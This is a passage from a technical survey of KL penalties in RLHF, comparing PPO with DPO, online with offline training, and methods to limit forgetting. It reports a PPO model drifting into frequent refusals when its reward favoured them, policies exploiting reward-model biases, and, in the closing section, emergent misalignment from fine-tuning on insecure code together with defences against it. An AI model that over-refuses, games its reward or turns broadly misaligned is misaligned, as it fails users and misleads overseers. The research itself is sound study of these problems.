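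Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with a checker. Subtracting $k_1$ from the reward gave better results than adding $k_3$ to the loss at $\beta=0.05$. The relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. A smaller $\beta$ gave higher accuracy with both methods, as expected with an exact checker.

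The penalty helped in a different way when responses came from versions of the policy several updates old. In those runs, training was unstable without a penalty, and either of the two stable forms steadied it with $\beta$ at only 0.005. The penalty cannot have helped by protecting against reward errors, because the checker was exact.

Old responses also bias the penalty's gradient. Liu and colleagues point out that PPO corrects for this when the penalty is part of the reward, but implementations that put the penalty in the loss usually omit the correction. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines which weights each version of the penalty needs.

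### A conflict with PPO's clipping

PPO's clipping keeps each update close to the recent policy, while the penalty pulls it towards the original reference. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two come into conflict. Early in training, the recent policy and the reference are almost the same. As they separate, fewer policies are close to both, and good ones may not be among them.

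He and colleagues replace the single penalty with two, one for each anchor:

$$\beta\big(\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+(1-\alpha)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\big)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original reference and $\pi_t$ the recent policy. They prove that this equals a single penalty towards a blend of the two, proportional to $\pi_0^{\alpha}\pi_t^{1-\alpha}$, so the anchor moves part of the way with the policy. For example, if the reference gives a response a probability of 0.02 and the recent policy gives it 0.32, an even blend gives it 0.08 before rescaling.

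Models were trained to be helpful on Anthropic's dialogue data, and a larger language model judged their answers to 1,000 test prompts. Standard PPO beat the starting model 80.9% of the time. With the two penalties, the win rate was 88.4% without clipping and 90.4% with it. Clipping did no harm once the reference could move, so the fixed reference seems to be a more important restriction than clipping.

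The moving anchor also weakens the penalty over time. If training continues until the policy stops changing, the best policy is the one an ordinary penalty of strength $\alpha\beta$ would give. A weaker penalty might therefore explain some of the improvement, but He and colleagues report higher reward even at the same distance from the reference.

### Penalising drift in the prompts

A language model assigns a probability to any text, including the prompt. *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (Zhou, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses this in Environment-Regularized Policy Optimization (ERPO), which drops the penalty on responses and instead penalises changes in the probability of the prompts. The algorithm stores each training prompt's log probability under the original model and uses a $k_3$-style term to keep the current value close to it. A second component gives more weight in training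 to prompts that had a higher probability under the original model.

This regulariser needs prompts but no labels or responses. Like the pretraining term in InstructGPT, it acts on already written text, but ERPO holds the probability of that text steady instead of raising it.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,500 mathematics problems, using a checker to grade the answers. Accuracy averaged 27.4% with GRPO and 33.6% with ERPO across six benchmarks and sampling temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5 (higher temperatures make the output more random). They then tested the two components separately on one benchmark, MATH500.

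| Method | Accuracy at temperatures up to 1.0 | KL on prompts | KL on responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the usual penalty | 68.8% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| GRPO with prompt weights added | 76.1% | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| GRPO with the prompt penalty instead | 80.9% | 0.004 | 0.10 |
| ERPO (prompt penalty and weights) | 78.7% | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The usual penalty kept responses close to the reference, but the model's probabilities for the prompts drifted. The prompt penalty almost eliminated that drift, and responses moved only slightly further from the reference. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the prompt penalty, since adding the weights did not help at these temperatures.

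The size of the benefit depends on the settings. With 16 responses per prompt instead of eight, GRPO reached 75.2% accuracy and ERPO 77.8%. Lowering the prompt penalty's coefficient from 0.01 to 0.005 cut ERPO's accuracy from 78.7% to 59.9%. In 1,000-step runs, ERPO also declined, though much less than GRPO.

Zhou and colleagues report that training without a KL term failed to converge, so they give no scores for it. This result contrasts with the recipes that dropped the penalty successfully, and with Ackermann and colleagues' results for a checker. Zhou and colleagues' experiments all used Qwen models and mathematics problems, where the reward was reliable, so they do not test whether keeping the prompts' probabilities steady would protect a policy from errors in a learned reward.

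## Comparisons of PPO with DPO

People who favour training on prompt-only data most often cite experiments in which PPO beats DPO. These results are hard to interpret because the two algorithms differ in several ways.

### Safety

Xu and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on the preference data from *Safe RLHF*, in which experts labelled pairs of responses for helpfulness and safety. Training favoured the more helpful response if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They started from Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. In some runs, they first fine-tuned it further on the safe responses in the preference data. Helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, a model from the dataset's developers, so a negative score means less helpful than Beaver.

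| Training | Extra fine-tuning on safe responses | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | No | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| PPO | No | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| DPO | Yes | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| PPO | Yes | 99.6% | 4.47 |
| Repeated DPO, first round | Yes | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Repeated DPO, fourth round | Yes | 99.9% | −2.96 |

Starting from the same model, PPO reached a safety rate 44 points higher than DPO's. Part of this gap came from a mismatch between the starting model and the preference data. Extra fine-tuning reduced the mismatch and raised DPO's safety rate by 16 points.

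Repeated DPO replaces the stored pairs with the model's own responses. In each round, the current model writes new responses, a learned reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs with the latest model as its reference. The safety rate reached 99.7% by the second round without PPO or its separate KL penalty, but the model remained much less helpful than the one trained with PPO.

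PPO also depended heavily on which labels were used to train the reward model. Xu and colleagues removed all pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe, so the remaining labels concerned only safety. PPO's helpfulness fell to −8.04 and its safety rate to 94.9%, as the model often refused to answer. DPO scored −2.86 and 95.8% on the same data, though it had the benefit of the extra fine-tuning. The KL penalty did not stop PPO from drifting into refusals when the reward favoured them.

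### Dialogue and code

On Anthropic's dialogue data, the Llama 2 7B starting model scored 0.532, DPO 0.611, repeated DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718, according to a reward model not used in training. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers on 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's on 30, with 28 ties. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five. Human raters also favoured PPO, by 45% to 29%. Its lead over repeated DPO was smaller, at 38% to 33%.

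Both algorithms did worse with fewer kinds of label. When Xu and colleagues used only the helpfulness subset of the preference data, PPO's score fell to 0.602 and DPO's to 0.544. PPO lost more than half of its gain over the starting model.

PPO and DPO differed most on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. For each problem, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model wrote 1,000 programs, which the researchers ran on public tests before submitting ten. The starting model solved 15.2% of the problems, compared with 22.4% after PPO, 3.2% after repeated DPO, and none after DPO on stored programs. The model trained on stored programs produced many meaningless snippets.

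PPO's reward in this experiment came from test cases, so there was no reward-model error. The tests also gave PPO more information than DPO had, because they correctly evaluated every new program. In the dialogue experiment, however, PPO's reward model learned about human preferences only from labels that DPO could also use.

Repeated DPO also used test results for the model's own programs, yet it did worse than the starting model. On APPS, another programming benchmark, Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response whenever all five of the model's attempts failed. Many pairs may therefore have contained text the model would rarely write, which could explain some of the drop in performance.

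PPO's success on code also took careful tuning. On interview-level APPS problems, the 34B starting model solved 10.1% and basic PPO only 2.4%. Rescaling the learning signal within each batch raised PPO to 11.4%, and larger batches raised it to 14.6%. The best result, 18.0%, came from using a slowly updated average of recent policies as the reference policy, which let the model move further from its starting point. In the dialogue experiment, updating the reference made almost no difference.

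### A smaller average gap

Ivison and colleagues compared PPO with DPO on five preference datasets, starting from TÜLU 2 13B. PPO's average score was higher on every dataset, by 0.1 to 1.2 points (mean 0.7). Its advantage was largest on coding (2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but it scored 2.5 points lower than DPO on truthfulness. The PPO models were much more likely to work through mathematics problems step by step, which may explain the gain in reasoning even if PPO and DPO models drifted equally.

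Ivison and colleagues found that the choice of preference data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. DPO scored 4.3 points higher with UltraFeedback than with Stack Exchange data, about six times PPO's average advantage over DPO. On the Anthropic dialogue data, where Xu and colleagues found a clear lead for PPO, the two algorithms differed by only 0.1 points. These results do not conflict, because Ivison and colleagues started from a model that already followed instructions well and measured a wider range of abilities.

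### Learning from fresh responses

PPO may outperform DPO because a policy learns more from responses it currently writes. Stored pairs can correct mistakes the policy no longer makes and miss its new ones. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* finds that newly sampled responses help most when the best responses are rare under the reference policy, because the policy can move towards them gradually. If good responses are already common, offline training, which uses only stored responses, can work well. This would mean that the KL penalty may limit PPO's gains by discouraging the policy from moving towards those rare responses.

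In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested this by changing the source of the responses while keeping the prompts and the loss the same. They trained models with 770 million parameters using IPO, a close relative of DPO, and judged the responses with a larger preference model instead of people. Online training reached a higher peak win rate than offline training on all four datasets. It also generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model, so its advantage was not simply due to drifting less.

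They then saved every labelled pair from the online runs and trained new models on the same pairs in random order. This barely improved on ordinary offline training, except on a dataset of votes from a chatbot comparison site. Shuffling the pairs only a little did no harm. On most datasets, therefore, the responses had to come from a recent version of the policy, and covering more responses was not enough.

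*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a later study, supports this with larger models. It trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of the model's own responses. A checker labelled the pairs for mathematics, and a reward model labelled those for chat. Offline DPO used responses from the starting model throughout, while the other versions generated new ones during training.

| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
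|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 39.4 |
| DPO, new responses every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% | 61.1 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 59.1 |

On chat, refreshing the responses added about 30 points on AlpacaEval without a better reward model. Responses that were ten steps old worked almost as well as current ones, which is consistent with the shuffling experiment. DPO also improved on the starting model in mathematics, where it learned only from pairs of the model's own answers, but it did not do so in the code experiments.

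Fresh responses do not always help. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, offline DPO improved on the baseline by about 0.6 points, while online DPO with the same reward model stayed within 0.2 points of it. *CroCo* attributes this to online training giving the policy repeated chances to exploit the reward model's biases, whereas offline DPO uses the reward model only once, to label the data. The previous study also used a reward model separate from the policy, so online training does not necessarily fail for this reason. *CroCo*'s reward model may have been easier to exploit in some languages.

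### A better judge than writer

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2025) objects that sampling alone cannot add information about human preferences. If a reward model learned from the stored labels, its scores for new responses contain only information already in those labels. The paper proves that online and offline methods have the same solution when training is exact and the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards.

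They argue that online training works better in practice because judging a response is often simpler than writing one. A reward model can then learn a simple rule from limited labels, and reinforcement learning only has to search for policies that do well under that rule. DPO has to learn the more complicated policy directly.

To test this, they trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss for both methods. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same labels. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a pair. Online training beat offline training by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points, whether the preference dataset was large or small.

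The reward model was also better than a DPO policy at predicting which of two unseen summaries people preferred. A policy trained without a reference model was more accurate than the DPO policy but less accurate than the reward model, so part of DPO's disadvantage came from its dependence on the reference model. Reward models much smaller than the policy selected good summaries almost as well as larger ones, which fits the idea that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

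The advantage of online training nearly disappeared when the task was to write two-word summaries. Swamy and colleagues expected this, because writing two words should be about as simple as judging them. But there are also far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, so stored pairs can cover more of the possibilities. The explanation based on coverage therefore also predicts this result.

Another of their experiments makes the source of the responses look more important. They replaced the stored pairs with summaries from the starting model, labelled by GPT-4o. Offline DPO then did about as well as one round of online DPO from the same starting model. A further round, on responses from the DPO-trained policy, still improved the win rate. The reward model's better judgement may thus be useful mainly for scoring responses that the policy produces after some training.

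### The DPO loss

DPO's loss could also be responsible, since it rewards a wider gap between the probabilities of two responses even if both become less likely. Tang and colleagues observed this with IPO. Policies trained offline identified the preferred response in the dataset 60–70% of the time, compared with less than half the time for policies trained online. But offline training lowered the probability of writing that response more than online training did, and the online policies wrote better responses.

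The loss cannot explain the whole gap, because online training also did better when both methods used IPO or DPO. In the Llama experiments, online DPO did at least as well as GRPO, which has a different loss.

Tang and colleagues also tried a loss that only raises the probability of the better of two responses. Online training still did better on two of three datasets. With this loss, however, shuffled data from the online runs worked about as well as online training. Outdated responses therefore seem to do more harm when the loss also lowers the probability of rejected responses.

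### The penalty on unlabelled responses

Xu and colleagues attribute PPO's advantage over DPO to the KL penalty on PPO's sampled responses. PPO is less sensitive than DPO to a poor match between the reference policy and the preference data, which supports this explanation. On APPS, a 13B model trained with DPO solved 12.8% of problems with a fine-tuned reference model and 0.24% with one that was only pretrained. With PPO, the figures were 15.1% and 13.8%.

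Experiments that use one loss for online and offline training do not rule out this explanation, because changing the responses also changes the penalty. With $c$ as a target gap, the IPO loss for a pair is

$$\big(\rho_\theta(y_w)-\rho_\theta(y_l)-c\big)^2 = \big(\rho_\theta(y_w)-\rho_\theta(y_l)\big)^2 - 2c\,\big(\rho_\theta(y_w)-\rho_\theta(y_l)\big) + c^2$$

The squared difference on the right can be computed without a preference label. Like the similar term in DPO's loss, it acts as a reverse KL penalty when the responses come from the current policy, but it doesn't do so reliably on stored responses. Online IPO therefore contains the same kind of penalty as PPO, as does online DPO early in training. Swamy and colleagues count the shared regulariser as evidence against this explanation, but its effect on stored responses differs from its effect on responses from the current policy.

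Removing the penalty gives better evidence. In the dialogue experiment, Xu and colleagues' PPO scored 0.718 with $\beta=0.1$ and 0.705 with $\beta=0$, while DPO scored 0.611. The penalty thus accounted for only about an eighth of PPO's lead, and doubling it to 0.2 removed most of that lead. Even with $\beta=0$, however, clipping and choosing the best checkpoint still limited drift. Online training also kept an advantage when Tang and colleagues used a loss that only raises the probability of the better response and contains no reference policy.

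The penalty mattered more in other settings. On APPS, setting $\beta$ to zero lowered the 13B model's PPO result from 15.1% to 13.0%, compared with 12.0% for repeated DPO. Since the reward was exact, the penalty must have helped in some way other than limiting reward-model errors. Ivison and colleagues found that weakening the penalty reduced overall performance sharply with a 13B reward model, but much less with a 70B one. HyPO's higher win rates also suggest that a sampled penalty can help DPO, though HyPO still fell short of published PPO results.

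### What the comparisons say about prompts

In most of these experiments, the advantage of online training did not depend on extra prompts. Ivison and colleagues gave PPO the prompts from the same dataset that DPO used. The chat experiment with Llama used 1,000 prompts, and its large gain came from refreshing the responses to them.

Swamy and colleagues added prompts by taking Reddit posts from the supervised fine-tuning data, having the policy summarise them, and using the reward model to label the summaries. This nearly tripled the training data for online DPO but barely changed the win rate. The new posts were similar to the old ones, and the original dataset was already large, so the experiment does not rule out a benefit from more varied prompts, or from extra prompts when labelled ones are scarce.

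If PPO outperforms DPO, the result can be evidence that generating and scoring fresh responses helps, but it cannot show that new prompts regularise the policy when both algorithms use the same prompts. When PPO receives extra prompts, their effect is mixed with the effects of the other differences between the algorithms.

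## Measuring drift on prompts outside training

PPO and HyPO apply the KL penalty to the prompts they train on. Users later send the model other prompts, and forgetting mostly affects tasks that weren't sampled in training. So it matters whether a penalty on one set of prompts also preserves the model's behaviour on others.

### A bound for each set of prompts

Suppose a benchmark scores every response between 0 and 1, and let $S_\pi(x)$ be a policy's average score on prompt $x$. Then for any distribution of prompts $\mathcal{D}$,

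$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[S_\pi(x)-S_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(x)\big]\Big| \le \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)}\right]$$

On a single prompt, the average scores of two policies can differ by at most their total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of responses. By Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between the policies, taken in either direction. Averaging over prompts gives the bound.

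If the divergence is 0.02 nats on every prompt, the score can therefore change by at most 0.1. The bound is almost exact here, since raising a success rate from 50% to 60% takes at least 0.0201 nats. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, prove a looser version with $2D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ under the root, which would allow a change of 0.2.

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes the bound in terms of tokens. A 100-token response stays within 0.02 nats only if the average divergence per token is at most 0.0002. Above 2 nats per response, the bound exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. HyPO's summaries ended 27 to 49 nats from the reference, so the bound guarantees nothing about them, even on the kind of prompt HyPO penalised.

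The same $\mathcal{D}$ appears on both sides, so a small divergence on chat prompts limits the change on chat prompts only. A policy could match the reference exactly on all of them and still get every mathematics problem wrong. Adding a few mathematics prompts to the penalised set does little to fix this. If they make up 1% of the set and the average divergence over the whole set is 0.02 nats, the divergence on mathematics could be as high as 2 nats, which makes the bound useless. With a 10% share, the divergence could be as high as 0.2 nats, which allows a change of up to 0.32.

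The policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so a penalty on training prompts may also limit drift on other prompts, but only experiments can show by how much.

### Predicting forgetting from the new task

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that divergence on a new task is a good predictor of how much a model forgets old ones. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and trained a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. For each task, they compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. They used six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and programming, to measure what the language models forgot.

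They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on the old ones. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only by losing a good deal of earlier ability, most of all on mathematics.

To look for the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues built a smaller problem. They trained a network to classify pictures of clothing and to identify whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, counting any even digit as a correct answer for an even image. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing, using about 500 runs and checkpoints per method. A quadratic function of the forward KL on the digits explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both kinds of training. Reverse KL explained 93%, and various measures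 of how far the weights had moved explained 34–58%. In the language models, forward KL explained 71%.

Because the problem was small, Shenfeld and colleagues could also calculate which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting policy. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the answers of a network trained by reinforcement learning gave about the same trade-off as reinforcement learning itself. Forgetting therefore depended more on the learned distribution than on the algorithm that produced it.

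Reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the starting policy. Suppose, for example, that the starting policy gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and a wrong answer 0.6. Removing the wrong answer and rescaling gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The reverse KL from the starting policy is then 0.92 nats, the least possible for a policy that is always right. Supervised training that always used the less likely correct answer as the label would move the policy 2.30 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for rewards of 0 or 1, policy-gradient training converges to the closest successful policy. Their proof requires a convex family of policies, a condition that neural networks do not generally meet.

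These results are consistent with the bound. Low drift on the new task can predict low forgetting without guaranteeing it, and the relationship depends on how a particular network shares its weights between tasks. The language-model experiments did not vary the penalty, so they link low drift with low forgetting but do not test whether penalising drift on the new task would reduce forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues say that they have no mechanism to explain the link and have not tested it in the largest models.

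Khan and colleagues also found that models forgot more when they had moved further from the starting policy, as measured on new-task prompts. Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct scored 80.5% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, before training on other tasks. It scored 42.7% after supervised fine-tuning and 80.2% after GRPO. Their method, TMS, fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model on responses saved at ten points in an earlier supervised run, mixed with some of the original answers. TMS requires no reward, and the model trained with it scored 79.2%.

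One baseline, fine-tuning on the starting model's own responses to the new task's prompts, fits the pattern less well because it still reduced the score to 51.8%. Training on the reference model's responses is evidently not enough to keep a policy close to that model on other tasks.

### Fresh responses without a penalty

Shenfeld and colleagues used no KL penalty, so something else must have kept their policies close to the starting model. To find out what, they compared four training methods on the science questions. GRPO and a simpler method that trained only on the model's correct answers both used fresh responses. The other two methods used stored responses. One trained only on correct answers, and the other, SimPO, trained on pairs of correct and incorrect answers. The two methods that used fresh responses caused less forgetting, and learning from incorrect answers made little difference.

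Chen, Razin and others reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing* (2025). According to *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Chen and colleagues attributed the reduced forgetting to the on-policy data, not the explicit KL penalty, and found that even approximately on-policy responses reduced it substantially. On this account, the policy benefits from writing its own responses to whatever prompts it is learning from and does not need extra prompts.

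Wang, Sun and colleagues also show that drift can be controlled without fresh responses. Their supervised method moves the model towards a fine-tuned copy in small steps, each aimed at a blend of the current model and the copy. On two calculation tasks, ordinary fine-tuning cut performance on general benchmarks by more than 53%, while the gradual method cut it by less than 5%. Both methods trained only on the target task's data, so limiting drift on that data protected other abilities.

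Two results from 2026 make on-policy training look less reliable. Luo and colleagues trained vision-language models on five recent tasks in turn, including medical images, navigation and financial charts. They chose tasks whose answers were unfamiliar to the model because they suspected that the datasets in earlier studies might have appeared in pretraining, making the abilities easier to retain. Performance on earlier tasks then dropped sharply under both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning.

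GRPO's KL penalty, which applied only to the current task's prompts, did not reduce this forgetting and made new tasks harder to learn. Luo and colleagues attribute the failure to the choice of prompts, as the bound would suggest. The form of the penalty may also have contributed, because the version GRPO usually uses only weakly discourages out-of-distribution responses.

In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). In SDPO, the policy writes a response, and a second copy of the model acts as its teacher, with access to extra information such as a solution. Training moves the policy's probability for each token towards the teacher's. The researchers trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order.

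With a frozen teacher, SDPO at first did better than GRPO, raising accuracy on competition mathematics from 32.7% to 56.4%, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. By the end of the task sequence, SDPO's mathematics accuracy had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use accuracy was 9.9%, far below where it started. When the teacher was updated at a rate of 5% per step, the model's accuracy fell to near zero after the third task. GRPO finished above the starting model in every category.

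Training on fresh responses, as SDPO does, is not enough to prevent forgetting. A teacher given one solution may favour that solution's style over other correct answers, which moves the policy further than success requires. Wang, Zhao and colleagues prove that this extra movement, relative to the closest policy with the same success rate, equals the sum of the per-token divergences between the teacher's target and that closest policy. In RLHF, a learned reward that scores one style higher could have a similar effect.

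### Penalising drift on an old task

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides the most direct test of a penalty on unrewarded prompts. It trains three Qwen3 models with GRPO, first on mathematics for 200 steps, then on chat prompts for 600 to 800 steps with a learned reward model. During chat training, it applies a KL penalty relative to the mathematics-trained model on 512 of the earlier mathematics prompts. Those prompts earn no task reward, and the chat prompts have no penalty.

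With reverse KL, the policy generated fresh responses to the mathematics prompts and was penalised for diverging from the earlier model, a method also known as on-policy distillation from an earlier checkpoint. With forward KL, the policy was trained to imitate responses that the earlier model had generated in advance. Neither penalty needs labels, but the paper's own method, CoKL, needs a checker because it is a forward KL penalty applied only to correct responses.

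Each cell in the table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests, followed by the average chat score from the reward model.

| Penalty on mathematics prompts | 0.6B model | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | 45.9 / −12.9 | 58.6 / −8.9 | 69.8 / −5.1 |
| None | 4.1 / 74.0 | 35.0 / 37.5 | 56.0 / 49.1 |
| Reverse KL | 34.4 / 61.1 | 41.2 / 38.3 | 23.6 / 37.3 |
| Forward KL | 35.8 / 67.6 | 52.1 / 36.6 | 62.3 / 50.0 |
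| CoKL | 36.4 / 74.4 | 52.5 / 38.1 | 62.2 / 51.3 |

Forward KL prevented about three quarters of the drop in mathematics performance for the two smaller models and nearly half for the largest. It lowered the smallest model's chat score by about six points and made little difference to chat in the others. A label-free penalty can therefore preserve an old ability while the policy learns something else. In this case, the penalty worked by making the policy imitate stored responses rather than by penalising the policy's own responses.

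Reverse KL, the usual penalty in RLHF, was much less reliable. It helped the smallest model almost as much as forward KL, helped the 1.7B model a little, and left the 4B model 32 points worse at mathematics than training with no penalty. Reverse KL only slightly penalises a policy for dropping an old behaviour, which could explain a weak benefit but not such a large loss. The 4B model's chat score also fell, so that run may have been unstable. The researchers chose the penalty's coefficient using the 1.7B model, and it was the smallest value they tried, so it may not have suited the 4B model.

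Protection can evidently weaken even within one subject as problems become less like the penalised ones. With forward KL, the 4B model avoided 84% of the loss on unseen problems from the collection that supplied the 512 prompts, 39% on MATH500, a separate benchmark, and 12% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. The 1.7B model's results followed the same order, at 88%, 81% and 50%, but the smallest model's did not. The experiment did not measure other abilities, such as coding.

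Higher chat scores could partly reflect over-optimisation, because the same reward model supplied the training reward and judged the results. In a check of 240 responses, a different language model agreed with the reward model on which of two responses was better 74.8% of the time, excluding ties. The penalty also required extra computation. For the smallest model, the first training step took 310 seconds with forward KL and 205 seconds without a penalty.

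CoKL is based on a way of splitting the forward KL. Let $Z$ be the probability that a policy answers correctly, and write $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ for its distributions over correct and incorrect responses. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{B}(Z_{\text{ref}})\|\mathcal{B}(Z)\big) + Z_{\text{ref}}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^+_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^+) + (1-Z_{\text{ref}})D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^-_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^-)$$

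where $\mathcal{B}(Z)$ is again a coin that lands heads with probability $Z$. The first term holds the policy to its old success rate and the last to its old mistakes. CoKL keeps only the divergence between the correct responses.

The choice between full forward KL and CoKL can matter a great deal when the reward and the penalty apply to the same prompts. If the reference is right half the time, a correct answer has a reward of 1 and $\beta$ is 1, the best policy is right only 71% of the time under full forward KL, but always right under CoKL. This argument applies less directly to the chat experiment, which did not reward mathematics. There, CoKL raised the chat score by 1.2 to 6.9 points over full forward KL and changed the mathematics average by less than one point. Full forward KL therefore achieved nearly all the retention without a checker.

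*Dream to Remember* (2026) describes a similar penalty for robots. A learned simulator generates situations from earlier tasks, and the penalty keeps the policy's actions in those situations close to its previous behaviour, without needing a reward. This could help when developers can no longer access data from the earlier tasks.

### Defences against emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. This extreme case of drift outside the training prompts is called emergent misalignment. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues compared ways to prevent it, mainly in supervised fine-tuning (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2025). They trained models on harmful examples in code, law, medicine and security, then tested them on general questions.

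One defence against broad misalignment added a KL penalty towards the original model. The penalty used only the fine-tuning examples, but it was quite effective at preventing misalignment on other prompts and kept the answers coherent.

The penalty worked partly by limiting what the model learned. The penalised models mostly did not learn the narrow behaviour in the fine-tuning data, and they did poorly on a harmless arithmetic task that required answers unlike the original model's. Such a penalty discourages the changes that training is meant to produce as well as unwanted ones. Kaczér and colleagues also cite Soligo and others (2026), who found that the misalignment spreads again after a little more training without the penalty.

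Mixing in general examples had the opposite strengths. Kaczér and colleagues added harmless questions with good answers from a public dataset, in amounts from 1% to 50%. The models learned their new tasks well, but randomly chosen examples reduced misalignment only moderately and made more answers incoherent. The best results overall came from leaving out refusals and choosing examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. Because this defence relies on good written answers, it does not test prompt-only data.

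Another version kept only the dataset's prompts and had the original model write new answers, because the dataset's answers seemed to cause the incoherence. This is close to the forward KL penalty on mathematics prompts, except that it uses supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. It uses no labels on the general prompts and does not directly limit what the model learns from the other prompts.
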